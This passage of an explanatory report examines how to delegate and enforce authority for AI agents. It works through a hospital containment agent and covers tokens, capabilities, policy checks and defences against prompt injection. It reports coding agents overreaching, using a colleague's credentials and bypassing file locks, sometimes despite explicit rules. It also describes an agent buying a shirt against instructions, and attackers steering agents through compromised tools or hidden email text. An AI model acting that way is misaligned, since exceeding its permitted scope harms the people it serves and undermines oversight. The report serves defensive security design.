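Explicit limits also help a checker. According to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), an AI model that reviews an agent's requests does better when it is given the authorised scope. Details of the target can show the model what a file is, but not whether the agent may delete it.

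Some agents ignore even a clear prohibition. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions and had an AI model continue each one in the user's place, steering the coding agent into situations that tempted it to overreach. Across 900 such audits of three models, overreach was usually slight, with averages between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10. It varied more by situation than by model. For example, when an agent's own login failed and a colleague's was in a nearby file, the agents used the colleague's in only 1 to 6 sessions out of 100. In another situation, the agent needed to change a file that the system had locked. After the researchers added a rule against bypassing such locks to the project's instructions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing them entirely, but Kimi K3 did not.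 A principal who relies on written prohibitions therefore has to test them on the particular model.

The remaining option is to have the agent stop and ask when it is unsure, which the six agencies recommend as the default. In the coding tests, OpenHands, which is designed to ask before continuing, overreached substantially less than more permissive products such as Claude Code. The products differ in other ways, so asking may not be the only reason for the difference.

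Asking takes time, and someone has to be available to answer. It also works only if the agent notices there is something to ask about. In the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, models that continued the attack reasoned explicitly about real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of those runs, depending on the model. The hospital can name some triggers in advance, such as any deletion or any machine missing from the inventory, but this is another list, with the same risk of leaving something out.

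### A laptop that runs a medicine cabinet

At three in the morning, a hospital's containment agent finds malware on a laptop that is trying to reach other machines. The inventory lists it as a staff laptop, and the agent has isolated only four others in the past hour. But network traffic shows that the laptop also controls one ward's locked medicine cabinet, which may not open if the agent isolates the laptop.

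The grant allows the agent to isolate staff laptops and forbids it to touch medical devices, but its author did not consider a laptop that runs a medical device. Under the Restatement, actual authority ends when circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the act. The hospital had accepted that it might lose a laptop for the night, but not a ward's medicines. A human technician who had seen the traffic could not fairly defend isolating this laptop on the grounds that the grant covers laptops.

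If the grant only lists allowed acts, the request passes the check, as it did for the mislabelled pharmacy machine, and the agent isolates the laptop. The hospital could have left this laptop off the list only if someone had known about the cabinet. Leaving it off would also have prevented the agent from doing anything about the malware.

Suppose the grant instead includes a purpose, to stop intruders from spreading, and a prohibition, never to interrupt patient care. The agent now has a reason not to isolate the laptop, provided it links the traffic to the cabinet. But the malware keeps running, and if it reaches the cabinets on other wards, leaving the laptop connected will have interrupted more care than isolating it would have. The grant has no rule for weighing a certain interruption now against a possible larger one later.

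If the agent has to ask, it calls the security manager. It should also call the ward, because the manager may not know whether the nurses have a key that opens the cabinet by hand, and that matters more than anything about the malware. A fast worm could infect dozens of laptops before anyone answers.

The law makes some allowance for emergencies. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) mentions agency of necessity, which arises in narrow circumstances and does not depend on the principal's consent. Letting an AI agent decide for itself when such an exception applies would be unwise, because an attacker could then widen the agent's authority by faking an emergency. The hospital should write any emergency exception into the grant.

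A better grant would combine all three methods. The agent may isolate listed laptops without asking, unless there is any sign that the machine controls equipment. If there is, the agent calls the ward and the security manager while blocking all the laptop's connections except the one to the cabinet. If nobody answers, it keeps the block in place and keeps calling. The hospital would have to add partial blocking to the list of allowed acts and give the agent the permission to do it. The malware could still tamper with the cabinet while the agent waits, so the hospital has to decide in advance whether it accepts that risk.

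## Proving who is acting and on whose behalf

A grant can limit a delegate only if the system receiving a request can identify which grant the request relies on. Before the hospital's management console isolates a laptop, it must verify which program sent the instruction and whose authority that program is using. A request from a program that works for several people at once may correctly identify the program but name the wrong person as the one it is acting for.

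### The confused deputy

The best-known example comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how, about eleven years earlier, a compiler there had destroyed billing information.

The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. It recorded statistics about its own use in STAT, a file in the same directory, and could write debugging output to any file the user named. The operators gave it a licence to write to any file in SYSX so that it could update STAT. That directory also contained BILL, the billing file. A user who had learned the name told the compiler to put its debugging output in BILL. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the output overwrote the bills.

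Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found fault with each:

- The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere.
- It could refuse any file in SYSX, but the name SYSX did not exist when programmers wrote the code, and some users might have a right to write there.
- It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever the operators added one.

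The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct at first. It became wrong when the operators gave the compiler its licence.

Checking the compiler's identity would not have helped, because the compiler was genuine and had the licence. Checking only the user's rights would have protected the bills but stopped the compiler from updating STAT, which users had no right to change. The compiler drew authority from both the user and the operators, and had no way to specify which authority to use for a given file. Hardy called it a confused deputy for this reason. Tymshare added a command that let a program switch between its two sources of authority, but some applications soon needed more than two.

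In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies apply Hardy's term "confused deputy" to an AI agent. In their fictional example, an organisation uses the agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, when it installs the agent. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and sends carefully worded requests that get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The financial system receives each request from the real procurement agent, so the logs look legitimate and the organisation takes longer to notice the fraud.

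### Capabilities

Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The operators give the compiler a capability for STAT and nothing else in SYSX. A user who wants debugging output supplies a capability for the output file, which the compiler uses to write to it. A user with no right to change BILL has no capability for it, and so cannot make the compiler overwrite it by typing its name.

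On a single computer, the operating system can prevent programs from forging capabilities. Between computers, a digital signature prevents forgery. The issuer signs the token with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm who issued it and that nobody has changed it since. A signature doesn't prevent a thief from using an exact copy of the token, so some newer designs tie the token to a second key that only the rightful holder has, and the receiving system requires proof that the sender has that key.

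Capabilities would have limited the procurement fraud. Suppose a ward manager approves a $400 glove order and attaches a capability to pay the glove supplier up to $400, while the agent has no general access to the financial system. The attacker's tool can still request a payment to the attacker's account, but neither the tool nor the agent has a capability that authorizes it.

Capabilities protect an AI agent less completely than they protect a compiler. Programmers decide in advance which capability a compiler will use for its debugging output, but an AI agent decides based on what it reads, some of which an attacker may have written. If the agent holds capabilities for 30 open orders, a forged delivery note could persuade it to pay for goods that never arrived. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, argue that a document may supply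 facts for an agent's decision without having the power to authorise an action. Software can enforce part of this by giving the agent the capability for an order only after the warehouse confirms delivery.

### From a manager to a laptop

Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without revealing the password. The application receives a token and presents it with each request. OAuth's basic form suits one user and one application. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends it to cases where a program has to call another system on the user's behalf. The program sends its token to a token service, which returns a new token for the other system.

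The new token can represent either impersonation or delegation. Under impersonation, the token identifies only the user, so the receiving system cannot detect that a program is involved. Under delegation, the token identifies both the user and the program acting for the user.

South and colleagues describe a hypothetical doctor whose AI agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as having a doctor's abilities and opens all the patient records, including a video assessment with a specialist's voice recording. The agent can process only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written records and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the credential had identified the agent and its limitations, the portal could have requested that a person review the video.

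The hospital could use token exchange to connect its security manager to an isolated laptop:

1. At eight in the evening the manager signs in and approves the containment agent for the night. The hospital's token service issues a token with the manager as its subject, the person on whose behalf the agent will act. The token also lists the containment agent as a permitted actor.
2. The agent finds signs of an intruder in the east wing and wants a sub-agent to deal with them. It sends the token service the manager's token along with proof of its own identity. The service verifies both and issues a handover token, which the agent passes to the sub-agent with the task.
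3. The sub-agent sends the service the handover token and proof of its own identity, and receives a console token.
4. The sub-agent presents the console token to the management console. The console verifies the signature, confirms that the token is unexpired and meant for the console, and checks that its scope covers the request. Then it isolates the laptop.

| | Manager's token | Handover token | Console token |
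|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by | Token service | East-wing sub-agent | Management console |
| Subject | Security manager | Security manager | Security manager |
| Current actor | None yet | Containment agent | East-wing sub-agent |
| Earlier actor | None | None | Containment agent |
| Scope | Isolate laptops, lock accounts | Isolate east-wing laptops | Isolate laptop 114 |
| Lifetime | 12 hours | 10 minutes | 1 minute |

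The token service signs all three tokens, so an agent cannot create a token that gives it more authority. The console needs only the service's public key to verify them. But the hospital depends heavily on the service, because anyone who controls the service's private key can forge the manager's approval.

Each program also has to prove its own identity. Otherwise, the exchange can produce only impersonation, and the console's log would name the manager as the one who isolated laptops at 2:40 in the morning. Jones and colleagues warn that if the service does not authenticate the programs that contact it, anyone who steals one token can exchange it for others.

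The console token contains the whole chain, but under the standard, a system deciding whether to allow a request must consider only the subject and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". Suppose the hospital discovers that an attacker controls the containment agent, so it adds the agent to the console's block list. A request from the sub-agent would still pass, because the containment agent appears only as an earlier actor. The hospital has to block the containment agent at the token service instead.

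Several proposals from 2026 would make the chain more useful. A draft from the IETF (2026), the body that publishes internet standards, notes that token exchange has no standard way to preserve and validate the path across several exchanges. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a June draft by Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), defines six ways to do so, which differ partly in how much of the chain each recipient sees. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a more basic gap, the lack of a consistent way to record whether an actor is a person, an AI agent or some other program. All three are drafts whose details may change.

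### Narrowing, expiry and withdrawal

In the hospital's chain, each token allows less than the one before it, which engineers call attenuation. The OAuth standard permits attenuation but leaves the policy to whoever runs the token service. A request for broad access can cover more than the requester realises. For example, a program that asks for two kinds of action at two services is asking for both actions at both services.

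Without attenuation, a sub-agent usually ends up with either its parent's full token or no token of its own. The developer of one delegation system, writing for O'Reilly, gives the example of a finance assistant that is allowed to read a customer database and asks another agent to summarise some transactions. The second agent is then working with customer records although no rule gave it access, which the developer calls a ghost permission.

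Narrowing the list of actions is not enough if information can still flow outwards. In another of the article's examples, an agent that is allowed to read revenue figures passes them to a charting agent, which sends them to an outside service. Each agent stays within its scope as it understands it, but nobody has decided to let the figures leave the company. Zhou and Zhang state the general rule that permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. For instance, the right to read a document does not necessarily include the right to send it to anyone.

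Expiry limits the harm from a stolen or forgotten token. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that credentials expire when the job is complete and that organisations withdraw any extra rights as soon as a sub-task ends. They say agents should delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry timer and a recorded chain of grants. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only when a system starts. In another of their fictional cases, a customer support agent keeps relying on old authorisation decisions after an attacker takes over one of its components, so the attacker can use account functions that should have required a new check each time.

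Withdrawal is harder to enforce than expiry. A token exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the manager's token does not automatically cancel the tokens derived from it. Suppose she withdraws her approval at 2:00, just after the service issued a handover token. The sub-agent could exchange that token shortly before it expires at 2:10 and receive a console token that works until 2:11. The hospital can end access a minute earlier by never letting a new token outlast the one it came from. To stop the agents immediately, the console would have to check with the token service before every isolation that the manager's approval still stands.

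Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose making such live checks the normal method. They object that an OAuth token's contents stay fixed once a service has issued it, while an agent's situation keeps changing. They keep the delegations in a graph of links from people to agents and from agents to sub-agents. Each link can have conditions, such as expiring in ten seconds or applying only on secure hardware. When a sub-agent requests something, the system looks for a valid path back to a person and confirms that the object is within scope. It also applies the organisation's existing access rules unchanged. Removing a link takes effect at the next check and disables everything that depends on it.

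The two Huawei researchers measured the added delay on large artificial sets of rules. Their method requires every system that checks a request to have access to the current graph, which is easier to arrange within one organisation than between several.

Withdrawing authority is more complicated when a delegate works for more than one principal. If the east-wing sub-agent also serves the IT help desk, the manager's withdrawal should not stop its work for the help desk. VERA, a system Zhou and Zhang describe, keeps a shared agent available as long as one independent chain of authority to it remains valid. The hospital would still have to make sure that the sub-agent uses the help desk's authority only for the help desk's work. Otherwise, the sub-agent could become another confused deputy.

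### How four valid grants add up to 80 laptops

Attenuation limits each grant relative to its parent, but it can leave the combined total of several grants unchecked. Two sub-agents, each with the full limit of 20 laptops an hour, could therefore isolate 40. In a hospital with a sub-agent for each of its four wings, the total is 80, even though no sub-agent has a higher limit than its parent and every token passes inspection. If each sub-agent starts four more on the same terms, those 16 agents can isolate 320 laptops an hour.

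The O'Reilly article recommends giving each sub-agent strictly less authority than its parent, but this barely helps. Four sub-agents with limits of 19 each could still isolate 76 in total. The hospital's limit holds only if the sub-agents' limits, plus any allowance the containment agent keeps, add up to no more than 20.

The simplest way to keep four sub-agents within a combined limit of 20 isolations is to give each a limit of five, but this division may not suit the attack. If an intruder controls 12 laptops in the east wing and none elsewhere, the east-wing sub-agent has to stop after isolating five. The other seven stay connected, even though the remaining three sub-agents have 15 unused isolations between them.

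A shared counter avoids this waste. The console counts every isolation by any of the sub-agents and refuses the twenty-first. However, a badly built counter can let the total pass the limit when requests arrive together. Suppose the count is 19 and all four sub-agents request an isolation at the same moment. If the console checks the count for each request before recording any of the others, it gets 19 each time, approves all four, and the total reaches 23.

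To prevent this, the system must check the count and reserve a place in one indivisible step. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) build this into a payment design for ChainIT, the company they run. Their system reserves part of the budget before it issues a credential for a transaction, so two simultaneous payments cannot spend the same money. The credential works once, for one exact transaction, and expires quickly. In the hospital, the sub-agent would reserve one of the 20 isolations, receive a credential for laptop 114 alone, and use it at the console. If the isolation failed, the console would release the reserved place. If nobody could tell whether it had failed, the cautious choice would be to count the place as used until someone checked.

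Zhou and Zhang describe a research system, Bounded Agents, that also tracks shared budgets. Its guarantee about combined actions likewise assumes that the system admits requests one at a time.

The hospital also has to decide how to measure an hour. If the counter resets on the hour, the sub-agents can isolate 20 laptops at 2:59 and another 20 at 3:01. Counting the isolations in the previous 60 minutes prevents this.

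No sub-agent can act when the shared counter is unreachable, and an intruder might deliberately cause such an outage. As a compromise, each sub-agent could reserve three isolations in advance, leaving eight in the common pool. Each wing could then isolate three laptops during an outage, and the total would still never exceed 20.

### Authority between organisations

Inside the hospital, one token service issues every token and one console counts the isolations. When an agent deals with another company, that company has to judge the agent's authority, even though it did not grant that authority and may not be able to see its limits.

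Blackburn and colleagues point out that this problem is older than AI agents. A finance director may still have genuine credentials after her company has reduced her authority, or the company may send a payment to a bank account that changed after she approved the invoice. In their design, the payment system would confirm at the moment of payment that the authority is current. It would also tie the approval to a hash of the transaction, a short digital fingerprint computed from details such as the payer, payee and amount. Changing any material detail would change the hash, so the approval would no longer match. An agent could make payments within its limits on its own, but a person would have to approve the exact transaction if it involved a new payee or a higher amount.

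In February 2026, NIST asked the public how existing standards could apply to AI agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper, raise questions that any delegation system has to answer:

- How does an agent prove that it has the authority for a specific action?
- How should systems connect an agent's identity to a person's?
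- What does least privilege mean when nobody can fully predict which actions the agent will need?

The paper lists OAuth among the standards under consideration, along with SPIFFE, a way to give running programs their own cryptographic identities. One possible use case is agents that analyse security information and act on it, as the hospital's does. But the initial work covers only agents within an enterprise, where the organisation has more control over them and the systems they use, and excludes agents from untrusted outside sources.

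The comment period closed on 2 April. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, which have shaped a planned demonstration project, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the outline of a conference session scheduled for 10 November. The AI AGENT Act, a bill before the US Senate, would direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority to an agent.

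### Paying with a mandate

Payments are further along. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, is a published system for proving to other companies that a shopping agent has permission to buy something. Its standardisation is moving to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for its sign-in standards. AP2 uses mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorised. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

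AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants an agent to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The agent tells the user what it understands the task to be and drafts two open mandates, which state the conditions for the purchase and the payment.
2. The user reviews them on a trusted surface, a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model involved, and signs them. The mandates include the agent's public key, so that another agent cannot use them.
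3. The price falls to $95. The merchant signs a checkout record listing the shoes and the price.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for this particular purchase. Both contain a hash of the merchant's record.
5. The merchant confirms that the hash matches its own record and that the purchase meets the user's conditions. The company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment mandates in a similar way before releasing it.
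6. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

If the user is present, the process is simpler, because the user can approve the finished purchase directly and no open mandates are necessary.

*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, AP2's technical specification, requires ordinary, predictable code to do all the checking, even at a company that uses AI agents for other work. If every check passes, the records show that the merchant offered these shoes at this price, that the agent with this key chose them, and that the choice met the approved conditions. How strongly the records tie those conditions to the user depends on who signed the open mandates. The protocol also accepts signatures from agent providers on a trusted list, in which case everyone else must trust that the provider obtained the user's approval.

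The aggregation problem also arises here. An agent with one open mandate for shoes under $100 could present it to three merchants, each of which would see a valid purchase. Under AP2, an agent may present an open mandate again only after receiving a signed rejection of the previous attempt. But the specification also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so others cannot rely on the agent to follow this rule. The company that releases the payment credential is better placed to enforce it, because that company can record which mandates the agent has already used. The current specification does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another.

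Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a dispute that arises when companies lack such shared records. A user tells an agent, "Find me a shirt for less than $30, but do not buy it," and the agent buys one anyway. When the user challenges the charge, the retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the agent provider's records contain the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. The user may have given the agent general access to the shop weeks earlier, so the agent's token still worked at the checkout, while the instruction not to buy never left the agent provider's system.

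If all three companies had used AP2 and refused to act without mandates, they would probably have stopped this purchase, because the user had not signed anything that allowed it. AP2 would have helped less if the agent had drafted a mandate to buy a shirt and the user had approved it without reading it properly. The signatures would then prove that the user consented to the purchase, although the user had only asked the agent to search. Luitel suggests that the agent provider keep the user's exact words alongside the approved limits, so that an investigator can compare them. He also suggests that every company record the task under the same random reference number and keep a tamper-evident log, in which others can detect later changes.

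The AP2 specification does not cover dispute resolution or the rules for storing and retrieving the evidence. It therefore does not determine whether the user, the agent provider or the retailer pays for the shirt.

### Valid tokens and wrong acts

Even if every signature verifies, the scope narrows at each step, and the count is below 20, the console token shows only that the manager's authority reached the sub-agent. It is not evidence that an intruder was using laptop 114.

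The O'Reilly article recommends including a task's purpose in the token, so that reading a report to summarise it for the finance chief would need a different authorisation from reading it to send figures to an outside service. The hospital could add "contain an intruder" to each token, and the console could then reject a request to isolate a laptop for routine maintenance. But a sub-agent that has mistaken a nurse's software for an intruder's would present the same token as one that has found a real intruder.

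## Checking an action against the rules before it runs

Even with a valid token, the sub-agent should not be able to isolate laptop 114 until a program has checked its request against the hospital's rules. The sub-agent must not be able to bypass that program.

The standard design for such a check comes from the US Air Force. In the early 1970s it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel of experts how to stop a legitimate user who writes hostile programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the panel's answer, the reference monitor. This component compares every attempt to use a file, device or program with a list of what the user behind the attempt may do. It has to meet three requirements:

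- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every attempt.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson used a Honeywell computer to show how a system can fail these requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read from or write to a device, the program called the operating system, which mostly ran with the memory check suspended, even when it was working on a user's behalf. The check therefore did not run on every attempt. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely. Testers had also broken into it several times. Anderson put little weight on failed break-in attempts, because they leave a system's security unknown.

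Three years later, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) introduced the term complete mediation for the principle that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". The principle applies during start-up, crash recovery and maintenance as well as in normal use. For AI agents, Surapani and colleagues want a check whenever a model's request makes an outside system read, write, compute or send anything, even for reads that look harmless.

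### One request at the hospital

At 2:40 the east-wing sub-agent concludes that an intruder is using laptop 114. Its request goes through these steps:

1. The sub-agent sends the console its token, the action (isolate) and the target (laptop 114).
2. The console, which is the enforcement point, holds the request and verifies the token. It looks up laptop 114 in the hospital's inventory and does not rely on the sub-agent's description of the machine.
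3. The console tells the policy engine who is asking, for what action, on what type of machine, and how many laptops the agents have isolated in the past hour.
4. The policy engine finds a rule that lets containment agents isolate staff laptops while the count is below 20. No other rule forbids the request, so it answers "allow".
5. The console reserves a place in the count, isolates the laptop and reports the result to the sub-agent.

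If the target were a server, the policy engine would refuse the request because no rule permits it, without needing a rule that forbids it. Saltzer and Schroeder call this a fail-safe default. They reason that a mistake in a rule that grants access usually blocks something legitimate, so people soon complain, while a mistake in a rule that denies access usually lets something through and may go unnoticed.

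Refusing is not always safe for a security agent, though. If the inventory is offline, the console cannot determine what laptop 114 is, so it refuses the request and the intruder stays connected. The hospital could keep a recent copy of the inventory for outages, but the console would then sometimes act on old information.

No language model takes part after the sub-agent has sent its request, so a malicious email cannot change the console's answer.

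This protection fails if the sub-agent can act without going through the console. Suppose it has a login for the network switches, which someone gave it for diagnosing faults. It could then disconnect a server by turning off its network port, and the console would never receive a request. The hospital has to remove that login or put the same check in front of the switches. It also has to keep the agents off the machine that runs the policy engine, because an agent with administrator rights there could rewrite the rules.

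Zhou and Zhang describe several systems that, for this reason, place the check closer to the final effect. One intercepts a browser's web requests, since a check on the agent's tool calls may miss some of them. Another, ZTAC, identifies the object a request refers to before deciding, then confirms that the operation reaches the same object. This matters if the IT department reassigns the name "laptop 114" to another machine between the decision and the isolation.

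### Decisions that go stale

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a customer support agent that relied on permission decisions stored at start-up. The agencies call such a decision a stale "allow". The organisation had added another company's scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing its privileges, and had given it broad access. An attacker took over this component, used the account management functions, then moved on to neighbouring agents that handled billing and refunds.

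A new check for each request would have helped only if it tested something the attack had changed. Repeating the original check would have produced the same result, because the attacker controlled the same component with the same broad access. A rule allowing changes to an account only while its owner had an open ticket requesting them would have blocked most of the attacker's requests.

At the hospital, a stored decision could go wrong without an attacker. Suppose the console classifies laptop 114 as an ordinary staff laptop at eight in the evening and stores that decision. At one in the morning, a technician connects the laptop to a ward's medicine cabinet and updates the inventory. If the console relies on the earlier decision, it cuts off the cabinet, which it could avoid by checking each request and detecting the change.

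Saltzer and Schroeder accepted that systems could save time by remembering earlier decisions, but they wanted designers to be sceptical of the practice and to update remembered decisions systematically whenever someone's authority changes. They also saw a difficulty with actions already under way. If a file's owner withdraws a user's access while the user is working on the file, letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but stopping the work at once may cause serious disruption.

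An account lock has the same problem. If the agent locks an account at 2:00 for four hours and the manager withdraws the agent's authority at 3:00, no new request will pass, but the lock remains until 6:00. Releasing every lock automatically might let a real intruder back in. The hospital needs a rule for actions whose effects outlast the authority behind them, and probably a person to review the existing locks.

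### Checking the rules themselves

A reference monitor enforces a bad rule as reliably as a good one. A large organisation may have thousands of rules, and its staff cannot find the mistakes by trying every request. AWS uses a tool called Zelkova to search all possible requests at once, which Backes, Bolignano and colleagues described in 2018 in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*.

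Zelkova turns a policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. It then gives the formula to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. If no such values exist, the solver can prove it. To compare two policies, Zelkova uses the solver to look for a request that one allows and the other forbids.

Suppose the hospital's intended rule allows the agent to isolate only laptops. Someone tidying up the rules assumes that every machine on the network is either a laptop or a server, and changes the rule to allow isolating anything that is not a server. The two rules and the question for the solver are:

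- **Old:** action = isolate AND type = laptop
- **New:** action = isolate AND type ≠ server
- **Question:** is there a request for which New is true and Old is false?

For New to be true, the action must be "isolate" and the machine must not be a server. Since the action is "isolate", Old can be false only if the machine is not a laptop. The question therefore reduces to:

action = isolate AND type ≠ server AND type ≠ laptop

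The hospital's inventory has three types of machine: laptop, server and infusion pump. The solver returns a request to isolate an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient at a controlled rate. The edited rule allows the request and the old one forbids it.

Ordinary testing could easily have missed this. An engineer who shared the mistaken assumption would have tested laptops and servers, and the two rules give the same results for both.

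The solver can also check the reverse, whether the old rule allowed any request that the new one forbids. There is no such request, because a laptop is never a server, so the edit removed no permissions. If neither check finds a request, the two rules allow exactly the same requests. Running both checks is useful when someone wants to simplify a rule without changing its effect.

A person still has to judge whether the differences are intended. If the hospital had meant to add a fourth type, tablets, to the rule, the solver would return a tablet, and the manager would accept it. If the hospital has no trusted older rule, it can instead state a property, such as "no agent may isolate a medical device", and have the solver look for a request that breaks it.

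Zelkova shows that such checks can run at a very large scale. Backes and colleagues reported in 2018 that AWS systems called it many millions of times a day. In *A Billion SMT Queries a Day* (2022), Rungta described growth from a thousand solver calls a day to a billion over five years. The problem is very hard in the worst case, so some policies could take the solver an impractically long time, but the volume suggests that real policies rarely do. Few AWS customers write formulas, and AWS provides ready-made checks for common questions, such as whether a policy would make stored files public.

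AWS designed Cedar, its language for access rules, with this kind of analysis in mind. Part of the hospital's rule might look like this in Cedar:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"containment",
  action == Action::"isolate",
  resource
) when {
  resource.type == "laptop" && context.lastHour < 20
};
```

Cedar refuses a request unless a rule permits it, and a single "forbid" rule overrides any number of "permit" rules. It does not count isolations, so the console must supply the number from the past hour. The language has no loops, which helps a program translate its rules exactly into logic. Because the translation is exact, any counterexample the solver finds is real, and if it finds that none exists, the property being checked is proved.

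Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) introduced the language in *Cedar: A New Language for Expressive, Fast, Safe, and Analyzable Authorization*. On three example applications, Cedar decided requests 28.7 to 35.2 times faster than OpenFGA, the open-source engine that Ibrahim and Li built on, and 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego, another policy language. Cedar's own developers chose the applications and ran the tests. An agent has to wait while a request is decided. Comparing two versions of a policy can take longer without harm, because the hospital can do it before the new version takes effect.

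### Rules about where information came from

Rules like these check an action and its target, but not what led the agent to request it. If a malicious email contains an instruction to lock the night pharmacist's account and the containment agent follows it, the request is within the agent's scope, so the console allows it.

Information-flow control addresses this by labelling each piece of data with its source. When a program computes something from labelled data, the result gets the label too. The hospital could then have a rule against locking an account if the account's name came from an email.

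The best-known system of this kind for AI agents is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It develops an idea that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, to use two language models and let only one of them read untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains CaMeL with a user who wants to remind Bob of a meeting and whose last email contains Bob's address:

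1. A privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and labels it untrusted.
3. A quarantined model, which cannot use any tools, reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter gives the address the same label as the email.
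4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the rule for sending email. If the user's rules list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the system can ask the user.

Text hidden in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program had no access to the email, but the text can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. Willison's original design had no defence against this. CaMeL's labels and rules provide one that, unlike review by a second AI model, does not depend on recognising the attack.

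This separation suits the hospital's agent less well. An assistant that sends a reminder is given its task before it reads anything, but the containment agent has to react to alerts and logs, some of which an intruder may have written. The hospital could have the privileged model write a general plan in advance: read each alert, ask the quarantined model whether an intruder controls the machine, and isolate the machine if the answer is yes. An intruder's text could not make the agent email patient records to an outsider, because the plan contains no such step. It could still cause the quarantined model to answer "yes" wrongly, and the agent would then isolate a healthy laptop. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and their definition of a secure system permits it.

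### The price in completed tasks

The usual benchmark for these defences is AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, Slack messaging, banking and travel, as well as attacks hidden in the data that the agent reads. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes this performance as comparable.

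Later tests found a much larger drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw's own system. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL on the banking tasks. It completed 18 of 48 runs with its rules switched on, about half as many as with them off. Developers of competing systems ran both tests, using different models and settings from the original, so the results are not exact corrections of the 77% figure. But the pattern also appears when developers test their own designs. In *SPA* (2026), switching on flow checks reduced the share of completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%, while the attack success rate fell only from 0.4% to 0.0%.

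The rules will inevitably block some legitimate tasks, because a task can require what they forbid. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill described in a file, the amount and account number come from that file. A rule that bans payments based on untrusted files blocks the task even if nobody has tampered with the file.

Planning without seeing the data also makes models complete fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with no flow rules on 112 industrial maintenance tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench. The separation alone reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers first had to add a description of the output format to every tool.

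### Improvements in 2026

One improvement is to tell the planner about the rules. Earlier systems planned without considering them and then had actions refused. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) introduces Prudentia, which considers both the task and the rules when it plans. It completed more tasks than earlier systems that enforced the same rules, and needed less human approval. For agents that use a web browser, *SPIDES* (2026) measured how many tasks each defence could complete with a limited number of approvals, under the same security guarantee. SPIDES generally did best when few approvals were available. The test assumed an ideal user who never approves an unsafe request, which makes every system that asks for approval look better than it would with real users.

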